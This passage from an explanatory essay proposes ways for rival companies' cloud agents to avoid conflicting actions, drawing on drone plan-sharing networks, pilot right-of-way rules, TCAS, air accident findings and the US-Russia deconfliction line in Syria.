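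5. At 14:00:08 it delays the crossing to between 14:13 and 14:15 and files again, citing G1. The index accepts.

Both suppliers had checked the airspace before filing and correctly found it empty. Without the version check, both would have published their plans, and the plans would have overlapped. Suppliers must cite current version numbers again when a drone is about to start, in case a plan has changed since. They can also subscribe to an area to receive new and changed plans there without requesting them.

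### Priority, departures and failures

Under F3548-21, a plan must not conflict with one of higher priority, so a pizza delivery may have to make way for a medical delivery. Where the regulator forbids overlaps between plans of equal priority, the plan filed first takes precedence.

The American network had to support two priority levels by 6 March 2026. *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document by Lamprecht from the drone company DroneUp, states that an operator that wants the higher level must justify it to a network committee. The operator's flights may then overlap low-priority plans, including those of drones already in the air.

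A drone that leaves its blocks, or is in them at the wrong time, becomes "nonconforming". Its supplier publishes extra blocks that cover where the drone may go and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights. The index accepts these blocks without version numbers, even if they overlap other plans, because refusing them would only hide a drone that is already there. If the drone gets back to a plan without conflicts, it returns to normal status. If it stays outside for too long or its operator loses control, it becomes "contingent", and the only remaining step is to end the flight.

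When one copy of the index fails, suppliers switch to another. When a supplier fails, its customers cannot start new flights, so they lose business, but this creates no danger. A supplier that stops answering while its drones are flying is harder to deal with, because others can tell from the index that a plan exists but cannot fetch the details.

### What field tests found

*Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analyses a NASA test in Nevada and Texas that mixed real and simulated drones. The test used an earlier design, in which operators could agree to let their plans overlap and keep their drones apart by other means. Of 327 flights, 16 (4.9%) had overlaps without such an agreement, just within NASA's limit of 5%. All 16 were simulated.

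The 16 flights formed eight pairs, and in seven of them both drones used the same supplier. Rios and colleagues suspect that some suppliers checked new plans against those of other companies but forgot to check them against the plans they managed themselves. An operator with dozens of agents could easily make the same mistake.

A case from the test shows how one breach can lead to another. A real drone took off on a plan that overlapped that of a simulated drone already in flight, without an agreement between the two. The organisers then closed the surrounding airspace at a few minutes' notice. The real drone had permission to fly there, but it left its published blocks without updating its plan. The simulated drone had to leave, and its only way down led through blocks that the real drone had reserved. Someone who saw only a record of the final minute would have blamed the simulated drone.

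The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, tested the ASTM standard with NASA and six suppliers. According to the FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023), most plans were accepted on the first attempt, though one needed six. In New York, 101 high-priority plans affected 98 other flights. The operators of those flights took 74 seconds on average to replan, with times ranging from 9 seconds to almost 7 minutes. People did much of this work, so the figures do not show how fast software could do it.

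Departures from plan were a bigger problem, especially at the sites in Virginia and Texas. ASTM requires suppliers to warn each other within five seconds in 95% of cases.

| Test site | Flights analysed | Left plan as part of the test | Left plan unexpectedly | 95% of warnings arrived within | Slowest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 105 | 36 | 5 (5%) | 4.5 seconds | 272 seconds |
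| Virginia and Texas | 255 | 16 | 34 (13%) | 7.3 seconds | 84 seconds |

The unexpected departures in Virginia and Texas usually happened because a drone went off course or flew past its planned time, or because a supplier's software failed. The slowest warnings may partly reflect faulty data collection. Some software also required a drone to land before its operator could file a new plan, which doesn't help when the drone has to move immediately.

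The FAA listed several remaining gaps. Suppliers had not fully implemented "availability arbitration", the procedure for declaring a silent supplier out of service. The standard also gave too little guidance for when a high-priority plan conflicts with a low-priority drone that is already off course. The low-priority drone must give way but may be unable to.

### Eight thousand flights without a reported conflict

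In May 2025 the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing began sharing airspace near Dallas every day, which Wing (2025) described as a first for commercial drone delivery in the United States. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), the companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. Both flew on 30 of the 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. They reported no conflicts.

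The figures come from Flytrex and do not include the number of conflicts expected without the system, but a rough estimate is possible. If each company made six flights an hour at each location, for ten hours a day over 31 days, there would be 7,440 flights, close to the reported total. If each flight spent five minutes in the shared area, at random times, then each hour 6 × 6 × 10/60 = 6 pairs of flights from different companies would be there at the same time at each location, or 3,720 pairs in all. If 5% of those pairs had overlapping blocks, there would have been about 190 conflicts between plans.

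By this estimate, the system had a meaningful number of conflicts to resolve. But the 5% is a guess, and 0.5% would give 19. Traffic also roughly tripled from January to February, and uneven traffic produces more encounters than the same number of flights spread evenly.

Blocks are much larger than drones, so most pairs with overlapping plans would pass each other safely, and avoiding an overlap usually doesn't prevent a collision. If one overlap in a thousand led to a collision, 190 overlaps would cause 0.19 collisions on average, and the chance of having none would be about 83%. At that rate, two months without a collision would have been likely even if the companies had never exchanged a plan.

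The lack of conflicts between accepted plans is also unsurprising, because the system exists to prevent them. It would be more informative to know how many plans the companies had to change and how often a drone left its blocks while another was near. Lamprecht mentions a monthly report for members of the network, so some of this information may already exist.

ASTM estimates that exchanging plans makes a collision between drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate comes from a safety analysis with stated assumptions, not from accident counts. It depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones depart from their plans.

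### What the competitors still share

No company in this network can give orders to another company's drone, but all members go through the same admission process. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the United States presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes that process. A supplier signs a data-sharing agreement, joins committees that oversee the network, and shows that its software works with the others'. The FAA separately reviews the service and issues a letter of acceptance. Suppliers also need access tokens that the whole network recognises, so the network could in principle shut out a member that broke the rules.

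The arrangement is federated, but it needed a regulator to start it. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a Virginia Tech report, traces the project to a 2023 FAA policy change that added collisions between drones to the risks under review. Five companies joined at first, and McNabb reports 17 suppliers and operators by January 2026.

Two pending US rules would replace much of this case-by-case approval. Part 108 would set general conditions for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and Part 146 would put companies that supply data services to drone operators under FAA oversight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that exchanging plans should be one layer of protection, alongside devices that broadcast an aircraft's position and sensors that detect other aircraft.

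The FAA published its proposed Part 108 rule in August 2025 and sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. The final text was not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Companies therefore still depend on letters of acceptance and individual waivers.

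### Claims on resources

For software agents, the equivalent of an operational intent is a claim. A claim is a published statement that an agent will take certain actions on certain resources during a certain period.

| Part of the claim | Example from the cloud account |
|---|---|
| Agent and operator | A's update agent, with its signature |
| Resources | Servers 1 to 10 and everything that depends on them |
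| Actions | Log in as administrator, install programs, restart |
| Start and end | 00:51 to 01:30 |
| Priority | Normal |
| State | Planned, active, off plan or ended |
| Version number | A new random value after every change |

The customer, or the cloud provider on its behalf, would run the index. Filing would work as it does for drones, with a version check when the agent files and another just before it starts. The index would also notify operators with related claims. The agent would end its claim as soon as it finished.

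The test for conflict between drones has to change for agents, because two drones cannot occupy the same point but two agents can often use the same server. Both may read a log, but neither should restart the machine while the other is copying its disk. The index can list every overlap, and the agents can then apply a rule like *OpenKedge*'s, which treats two actions as a conflict only if they are incompatible.

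One index is enough for one account, and it is much simpler than the synchronised copies that drones use. A and B would run into problems if they kept separate indexes and tried to reconcile them. Rios compares two linked drone indexes to prisoners playing chess from different cells, each with his own board, which can work but is prone to error.

Claims need expiry times for the same reason locks do, but an agent that pauses may resume after its claim has expired, assume the claim is still valid and restart a server that B's agent is now examining. The cloud provider can prevent this by checking the claim with every change and rejecting changes made under an expired one.

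The agent should start updating a server only if enough time remains on its claim to finish. If the slowest server so far took seven minutes and the claim expires in five, the agent should renew the claim first.

### The night of the update, with claims

Even an urgent update can wait a few seconds for a claim. The night might then go as follows:

1. At 00:50:00 A's agent claims servers 1 to 10 from 00:51 to 01:30. The index accepts.
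2. At 00:50:02 B's agent, which last read the index a minute earlier, tries to claim servers 8 to 12 at 01:00 to copy their disks. The index refuses and lists A's claim.
3. At 00:50:04 B's agent has fetched that claim. A copy made during an installation would be useless, so it moves its work to 01:31, cites the version number and files again. The index accepts.
4. At 00:51 A's agent logs in to ten servers. B's agent finds an active claim that explains the logins and leaves the credential alone.
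5. At 01:10 server 6 fails to restart. A's agent amends its claim to include a replacement, and B's agent receives a notice before the new machine appears.
6. At 01:20 B's agent sees customer data leaving server 9 for an unknown address. It files a high-priority claim to isolate that server. The index accepts despite the overlap and notifies A's agent, which skips server 9.

Because the notice explains why server 9 is unreachable, A's agent has no reason to switch to a backup credential this time. The customer should decide in advance which events justify high priority and review each use of it afterwards. Otherwise both companies will soon mark all their work as urgent.

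A claim, like an exclusive area, also protects an intruder who has stolen A's key, but it narrows what counts as normal. If A's credential is used on server 11, or to download customer data that an update does not need, B's agent has better evidence of an attack than it had from forty unexplained logins.

The drone tests suggest that the weak point will be agents departing from their plans. Most test flights followed a planned route, but 13% of those in Virginia and Texas still left it unexpectedly. An agent often discovers what a task requires only while doing it, so its first claim will often be wrong. Short claims covering one step at a time would help, though agents would have to file more often. An agent that has gone outside its claim should report this at once, and the index should accept the report even if it conflicts with other claims.

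### Disclosure, oversized claims and operators that stay out

A published plan gives information to competitors and attackers. A rival could learn from A's claims how often A's updates fail, and an intruder could learn from B's claims when nobody is watching a server. The drone network limits this exposure by keeping full plans out of the index. According to Lamprecht, it also requires suppliers to delete each other's data after 45 days, with exceptions for incident investigations.

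Agents could follow the same practice and publish the resource, the type of action and the time, but not the reason. B could describe a search for an intruder as "reading, no changes". The customer should also log and limit queries, because an agent that asks about every server in turn can reconstruct everyone's plans. Agents still have to give up some secrecy, because others can't plan around a claim that reveals nothing.

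When the first plan filed takes priority, operators gain by filing early and claiming more than they need. If A claims forty servers for eight hours but works on each for only six minutes, it reserves 320 server-hours and uses four, or 1.25%. ASTM advises suppliers to keep blocks as small as safety allows, but F3548-21 sets no fairness requirements and only requires suppliers to log data for future rules.

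The customer could publish that percentage for each operator, cap the server-hours an operator may hold at once, and cancel claims that nobody activates within a few minutes of their start time. It should also count how often agents act outside their claims. Otherwise an operator could improve its percentage by filing claims too small for the work.

Publishing plans doesn't prevent conflicts with operators that neither publish nor read them. If a share *p* of agents takes part and encounters are random, both sides take part in only *p*<sup>2</sup> of encounters. At 90% participation that is 81%, so even a perfect system would reduce clashes only about fivefold. A hundredfold reduction would require 99.5% participation. Drones have the same problem with crewed aircraft, most of which will never file blocks of airspace. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) mentions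 a report by congressional auditors that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

In the cloud account, the customer can solve most of this by having the provider reject any change that no claim covers. A and B must then publish claims to work there. In an open environment, claims are voluntary, so a missing claim, like a missing signature, is only weak evidence of an attack.

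If the index fails, no agent can file or check a claim. A can postpone most updates until the index is working again, but B cannot delay its defence against an attack, so its agent needs rules it can follow without the index.

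## Default rules that need no message

While the index of claims is down, A's and B's agents can still stay out of each other's way if both already have a rule for which goes first. Each agent can apply this default rule without a message, using only what it learned beforehand and what it can observe. Pilots kept apart this way before aircraft carried radios, and many still do.

### How pilots keep apart without a controller

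In good weather, pilots of small aircraft often fly without speaking to air traffic control. Under US rules, their cruising altitude depends on their direction. More than 3,000 feet above the ground, pilots on a magnetic course from 0° to 179° fly at an odd number of thousands of feet plus 500, such as 5,500, and those on a course from 180° to 359° fly at an even number of thousands plus 500, such as 6,500. This keeps cruising aircraft heading in opposite directions at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. But courses of 10° and 170° both count as eastbound, so two pilots can follow the rule and still approach each other almost head-on at the same altitude.

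Right-of-way rules cover the remaining encounters. Two pilots who meet head-on both turn right. When two aircraft cross, the pilot who sees the other on the right gives way. A pilot who overtakes passes on the right. Powered aircraft give way to gliders, and gliders to balloons, because the less manoeuvrable aircraft is less able to get out of the way. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others.

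At an airfield without a control tower, pilots fly a rectangular circuit around the runway, normally with left turns, and land into the wind. A pilot who knows this pattern knows where to look for other aircraft. On a calm day the wind does not determine which end of the runway to use, so some airfields publish a choice in advance.

A pilot's last defence against a collision is to look out of the window. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes a regulation that requires every pilot to "see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits. The duty applies even when a controller is directing the flight.

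| Rule | What every pilot must know | What every pilot must perceive | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising altitude | Which levels go with which direction | Own course and height | Aircraft that climb, descend or converge on similar courses |
| Right of way | Who yields in each situation | The other aircraft's position, direction and type | Three aircraft converge, each with another on its right |
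| Traffic pattern | The circuit and the direction of turns | The wind and the runway in use | Calm air, or a pilot who joins from the wrong side |
| See and avoid | Where to look and how to escape | The other aircraft, early enough to turn | Darkness, blind spots, busy backgrounds |

The altitude rule requires the least, because a pilot can follow it without knowing that anyone else is there. Operators should prefer such rules for agents too, because a rule that depends only on an agent's own task and clock will still work when the agent cannot detect other agents.

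### Why a convention holds

The altitude rule needs little enforcement, since a pilot who ignores it meets oncoming traffic at the same height. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, people follow a convention because they expect others to, and they would have followed a different one if others had. For example, eastbound pilots could just as well have been assigned the even levels.

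Suppose two agents can divide a job in either of two ways, one of which is the convention, and the job succeeds only if they choose the same way. If the other agent follows the convention with probability *q*, following it succeeds with probability *q* and departing from it succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. Following is therefore better whenever *q* is above one half. An established convention is stable even if it is a bad one, because no single agent gains by leaving it.

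Right of way is harder to sustain because one party loses time. Suppose an operator loses 1 unit when its agent waits and 100 when its agent clashes with another. An agent that is supposed to yield will do better by yielding if the other agent has more than a 1% chance of going ahead. Most operators would therefore obey the rule without the threat of a penalty. But an operator can exploit this by making it known that its agents never yield, because careful agents will then give way to them even when the careful agents have right of way. The customer can discourage this by checking the log for agents that went ahead out of turn.

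All parties must also know the rule, as the Marines on Guam apparently did not know about the red smoke.

### Random retries and identical agents

When two aircraft cross paths, only one pilot has the other on the right, so both can follow the same rule and act differently. Software agents have no left and right, so if two copies of one model see the same situation, a rule such as "wait if another agent wants this server" will make both wait.

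Computer networks have long solved this problem with chance, as early Ethernet did. Suppose A's and B's agents both try to change the same virtual network and the provider rejects both requests. Each agent picks a random time slot for its next attempt. They choose among 2 slots the first time, 4 the second and 8 the third. Whatever slot one agent picks, the other picks the same one with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The chance that they clash all three times is:

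1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The number of slots grows because more than two agents may be waiting. Nine agents cannot fit into eight slots without a clash.

The calculation assumes the agents choose independently. If two copies of one model always choose the same slot, they clash in every round, however many slots there are. A shared preference for some slots also makes clashes more likely. If both agents independently choose slot *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, they clash with probability Σ*p*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. With eight equally likely slots, that probability is 12.5%. If both agents favour the same slot, each picking it 70% of the time and spreading the rest evenly over the others, it rises to about 50%.

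An operator should therefore not ask the model to name a random number. The software around the model can draw one from the operating system's random generator. This can still fail if two machines start from the same saved image, because their generators may begin in the same state.

Agents with unique identifiers don't need randomness to decide which goes first. If the agent with the lower identifier always has priority, a single comparison decides between any two agents. This rule also works for any number of agents, whereas under a rule of yielding to traffic on the right, three aircraft converging from evenly spaced directions would each have to yield to another.

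Under a fixed order, the same company always wins. To share the advantage, each agent can combine its identifier with the resource's name and the date, run the result through the same scrambling function (a hash), and compare the outputs. The registry should assign the identifiers, because an operator that chose its own could search for one that wins.

### How TCAS breaks a tie

Airliners carry a system that uses a tie-break of this kind. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. The US made it compulsory for large airliners under a 1989 rule, after a collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. An FAA booklet on the aviation safety site SKYbrary describes how the current type, TCAS II, tracks other aircraft and coordinates with them. An encounter between two equipped aircraft goes as follows:

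1. Each aircraft's transponder broadcasts a unique 24-bit address once a second. TCAS picks up the address and starts to query that aircraft, every five seconds at long range and every second as it comes closer.
2. The replies give the other aircraft's height and its distance, or range. From the change in range, TCAS calculates how fast the two are closing.
3. TCAS divides range by closing speed to estimate the time left. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart that close at 900 knots have 32 seconds. At 120 knots they would have four minutes, so distance alone is a poor measure of danger. TCAS also applies a minimum distance, because two aircraft that converge very slowly can be dangerously close with plenty of time apparently left.
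4. If the time runs low, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and starts to look for the other aircraft.
5. If the danger continues, TCAS chooses an order to climb or descend. It looks for enough vertical distance with the least change to the flight path.
6. TCAS sends its choice to the other aircraft over a data link, and the other system chooses the opposite direction.
7. Both systems may choose the same direction at the same moment. In that case, the one with the higher address reverses its order.

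TCAS does exchange messages, but only short automatic ones between the two machines. Nobody has to open a conversation or wait for a controller.

TCAS also gives partial protection against aircraft that do not have it. If the other aircraft has a transponder that reports its height, the equipped crew still receives orders and can avoid a collision on its own. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft with no transponder. It also cannot take a pilot's intentions into account. According to the NTSB, a crew in level flight may get an order because another aircraft is climbing fast towards it, even though that aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below.

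### Überlingen: two sources of instruction

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, although both had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS). All 71 people on board died, according to the FAA's accident summary, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

The Tupolev and the 757 were at the same height when TCAS warned both crews of traffic, 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Swiss controller, who was working alone, noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They had begun to do so when TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended.

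Either TCAS or the controller alone would have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended below the 757, which would have stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders when he gave his instruction.

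Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the German investigators attributed the crash mainly to human error. They also faulted the procedures for using TCAS as ambiguous, and that ambiguity helps explain the Tupolev crew's choice. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that a TCAS order takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

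Engineers later changed the software as well. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Version 7.1 of TCAS improved the logic for reversing an order when one aircraft moves against its instruction and the two end up in a "vertical chase". MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes a second correction. Some pilots had responded in the wrong direction to the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which doesn't specify one, so the new version replaced it with an order to level off.

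A's agent could face the same conflict if a default rule requires it to leave a server alone while B's agent is working there, but an engineer at A, who may not know about B's work, tells it to finish the update at once. Both operators should agree beforehand that a rule against an immediate clash outranks an ordinary instruction to continue a task. A's agent should then tell the engineer which rule it is following, so that nobody plans as if the update were finished.

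It should also keep watching B's agent after giving way. If B's agent unexpectedly gives way too, or moves to the same alternative server, the first decision no longer keeps them apart.

### Washington: what pilots can see

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. An air traffic controller was overseeing both aircraft but had made the helicopter crew responsible for staying clear of the jet. This practice, called visual separation, sets no minimum distance. Without it, the aircraft would have had to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

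About two minutes earlier, the controller had pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and looked like one of several points of light. The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft.

The jet was circling to land on runway 33, which handled only 5 to 7% of arrivals from the south the previous year. Radio interference had removed the word "circling" from the controller's message. The helicopter crew therefore expected the jet ahead and to the right, heading for the main runway, but it came from the left. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.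 The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew apparently never saw the jet.

More careful looking would not have solved the basic problem, which is that an aircraft on a collision course stays at nearly the same point in the windscreen and so does not catch the eye. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and move out of its path. The NTSB cites a model in which two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight and the chance of detection does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision. By these estimates, more than 15% of pilots without a warning would see the other aircraft too late. Australian investigators reported in 1991 that a traffic alert makes a visual search eight times as effective.

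The jet's TCAS announced traffic 19 seconds before impact but could not order a climb because it gives no such orders below 900 feet during a descent. Engineers had chosen that limit when aircraft waiting on the ground set off false alarms. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. In simulations of this encounter, allowing orders down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near miss by more than 65% with TCAS and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa, a newer system.

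Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height the orders stop, and only one knew. A pilot who does not know this height may take the absence of an order to mean there is no serious danger.

Most of the Army pilots interviewed also believed that flying at or below the published helicopter altitude kept them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the route to do that, so the pilots were relying on a convention that did not exist. They were also relying on altimeters whose permitted errors could add up to more than 100 feet. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude when the aircraft collided.

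An agent should check a server's current state just before changing it, rather than rely on the account's log, because log entries can arrive several minutes late. If A's agent takes two minutes to restart a server and the log is five minutes behind, B's agent will learn of the restart three minutes after it has finished. Another agent can still start work between the check and the change, so the provider should apply the same kind of version check to servers that the index applies to claims.

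### Conventions that models form by themselves

Language models can also develop conventions without instructions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a shared list. They were rewarded if the names matched and penalized if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and no agent saw the whole group. The populations still settled on a single name.

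Groups of agents settled on some names more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had shown no preference among them. A small difference in how agents react to an early success or failure may be enough to cause this, because each match makes the next one more likely. An operator that tests one agent and finds no bias therefore cannot assume that a thousand of them will treat every option equally.

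Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name, and a minority of these agents could move the whole population to that name. On a shared platform, a company with many agents could shift a habit in its own favour the same way, for example towards letting its type of task go first.

The game rewarded every matching choice equally, so it is more like choosing cruising altitudes than resolving a dispute over who yields. Conventions that form within one group also may not work when two groups first meet. A's agents might have learned that the newcomer waits, while B's have learned that the newcomer goes first. When they meet, both may wait or both may go ahead. Written rules avoid this problem if both companies use the same version.

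### Rules posted on the web

The web has had a written default rule for automated visitors since the 1990s. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages these visitors should not fetch. The file does not block them, so it works only if they read it and choose to comply.

For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and measured how well 130 self-declared bots complied over 40 days. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. This fits the difference between conventions and right of way, because a crawler loses little by slowing down but gets no content if it stays out.

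It is also unclear which agents the rule covers. Google, for example, says that its tools generally ignore robots.txt when they fetch a page at a user's request. An agent that shops for a customer could count as a crawler or as the customer's browser, and its operator has a reason to call it a browser. Whoever posts a rule for agents should therefore specify whether it covers agents that act for a person.

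Reid and colleagues expect any governance in open environments to emerge from many separate parties. Posted rules suit that setting because anyone can publish one. However, a resource owner should use them only for requests it can tolerate others ignoring, because anything more important needs an access control.

### Priority for those who can be seen

Part 108, the draft US drone rule, would tie right of way to being visible. Drones flying under it would have priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened public comment, lists them. A drone would have to yield:

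- to an aircraft that broadcasts its position through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C)
- to an aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the draft discussed right of way. Some objected that rules that varied by area would confuse pilots, and many saw practical problems in making crewed aircraft yield to drones. Many others supported wider use of position broadcasts, especially through cheap portable devices. DroneXL (2026) points out that many older and recreational aircraft lack ADS-B Out, so their pilots would have to buy equipment or give up priority. The final text may differ from the draft.

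The draft gives each pilot a private reason to become visible, and the same incentive could work for agents. If a signed agent with a published claim had priority over an unsigned one, A would gain from signing its requests even before other companies did. The incentive would also bring the scheme closer to the point where a missing signature is informative.

However, the draft would often put the duty to yield on the party less able to see. Outside the busiest areas, a drone would not have to detect a silent aircraft, so the aircraft's pilot would have to spot a small drone by eye. The Washington findings show how hard it is to spot even an airliner. An unsigned agent likewise cannot yield to a claim it has no permission to read. The customer would have to let any agent in the account see which servers are in use, though it could still hide the details.

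A party may also be invisible without knowing it. The Washington helicopter's transponder was switched on, but it did not broadcast ADS-B because it had been installed with the wrong settings. Under a rule like the draft, the pilot of such an aircraft could expect a drone to yield when it would not. The FAA has asked for comments on devices that alert the pilot if they stop working. The harmless test action before each update guards an agent against the same error.

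Priority based on visibility needs an exception for emergencies. Without one, a signed agent compiling a weekly report would outrank an unsigned agent stopping a data theft. Aviation similarly gives priority to an aircraft in distress, whatever equipment it carries. The customer can review an agent's use of the exception afterwards, like any high-priority claim.

### A set of defaults for the cloud account

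A and B could agree on a short list of rules that apply whenever the index is down:

1. An agent that is stopping an active attack goes first.
2. An agent in the middle of a change that it cannot safely interrupt goes before one that has not started.
3. A's agent starts routine changes only in the ten-minute periods that begin on the hour and at 20 and 40 minutes past. B's agent uses the periods in between. Each change must finish within its period.
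4. If both agents still want the same server, the order of their scrambled identifiers decides.
5. After a rejected request, an agent waits for a random time. After three rejections it asks a person at its own company.

The third rule needs only clocks that agree, so it works even if neither agent can see the other, but it is slow. Suppose A updates five servers at a time and each batch takes seven minutes. With a working index, A could update all forty servers in eight batches over 56 minutes. With the timetable's one batch every 20 minutes, the update takes 2 hours and 27 minutes. A and B should therefore use the timetable as a fallback and return to claims once the index works.

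On the night of the update, the index fails at 00:52. A's agent waits until 01:00 and begins with servers 1 to 5. At 01:04 B's agent finds customer data leaving server 3 and isolates it under the first rule. When server 3 stops responding, A's agent does not try its backup credential, because the rules allow for this interruption. It continues with the other four servers.

The rules keep the agents from taking conflicting actions on server 3, but A still has to contact B to find out whether the update caused the alarm and when the server will return.

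## Opening a channel to the other operator

Before A can ask B why server 3 stopped responding, the two companies need a channel. Armed forces use three kinds of channel to exchange messages with parties they do not command, including rivals.

With notification, one party announces what it is about to do or where its people are, and expects at most a confirmation. A hotline is a standing connection with someone on duty at each end, so either side can ask questions or object. A liaison officer works inside the other side's headquarters and can spot a conflict before anyone issues orders. Notification takes the least effort. A liaison officer is the hardest to agree on, because the host has to let an outsider watch its staff work.

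The software equivalent of a liaison officer would be an engineer from A who works alongside B's security team or can read its incident records. Two suppliers to one customer might accept that, but direct competitors rarely will. The arrangement also guarantees little, since the two American units whose boundary failed in 1991 had exchanged liaison officers.

### The line between American and Russian forces in Syria

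In autumn 2015 Russia began air strikes in Syria, where a US-led coalition was already bombing Islamic State (ISIS). The US and Russia signed a flight safety memorandum on 20 October. *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria* (Ferdinando, 2015) reports that it required professional conduct from aircrews, fixed the radio frequencies they would use and set up a communication line on the ground. It did not establish joint zones or provide for sharing intelligence or targets. Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement* adds that aircraft had to keep a safe distance, and that the Pentagon withheld the exact terms at Russia's request.

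The ground line connected the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar with a Russian base in Latakia, on the Syrian coast. The Pentagon described it as a backup, but officers soon used it every day. American officials counted 10 to 12 calls a day in August 2017, according to The Wire's *As Syria War Escalates, US and Russian Military Hotlines Get Increasingly Busy*. The Washington Times (2017) reported 15 to 20 a day that October.

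The line also stayed in use through serious quarrels. In April 2017 the United States used it to warn Russia shortly before firing missiles at a Syrian airfield. Gulf News' *US-Russia hotline is buzzing even after Syria strike* reports that as many as 100 Russian troops were thought to be at the airfield and that none were hurt. Russia threatened to suspend the agreement anyway. In June, after an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, Moscow said it would stop using the line, but Pulse Live reported days later that the calls continued. An American commander was still using it in late 2024, according to Meduza's *Pentagon says it used military hotline with Russia to communicate about developments* (2024).

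Keeping ground forces apart was harder than keeping aircraft apart. Both countries could follow aircraft on radar, and only a few air forces were involved. On the ground there were dozens of armed groups, some of which changed sides, and nobody had a complete picture. In the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022), the American colonel Robert Hamilton describes the call that led to a separate channel for ground operations. In 2017 a Russian general telephoned at night and threatened to attack a small American base unless the troops left within 48 hours. A young airman who happened to be on duty in Qatar had to interpret. The American commander, Stephen Townsend, asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and the Russian general backed down.

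Townsend then set up his own team of four interpreters, led by Hamilton. With an interpreter in the same room, he could mute the phone and ask what the other side really meant.

The line also carried threats and pretexts. By earlier agreement, Russian forces were to stay west of the Euphrates and American forces east of it, with a few exceptions. When America's Syrian partners advanced down the east bank, Russian officers would call to say they were about to shell an area where they believed ISIS was. The Americans replied that their partners were there. The Russians usually fired anyway, landing shells just ahead of the advancing troops and sometimes wounding them. They had received complete information in time, but they wanted to stop the advance.

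In a more encouraging case from Hamilton's Stanley Center account, the two sides met in Jordan later that year and drafted a more detailed dividing line. Lawyers in Washington objected to a few words, and neither government approved the text while Hamilton was there, but both forces generally kept to it. Engineers at A and B may likewise be able to start using a working rule before their lawyers finish the contract.

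By 2023 compliance with the flight rules was poor. Air Force Times' *Russians seem to be baiting US jets to dogfight in Syria* reports 85 Russian violations in about two months, by the American count. American and Russian troops had still not fought directly. The line probably helped, but both governments also had strong reasons to avoid a war, so the lack of fighting is not enough to tell how many accidents the line prevented.

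### Twenty-seven minutes on hold

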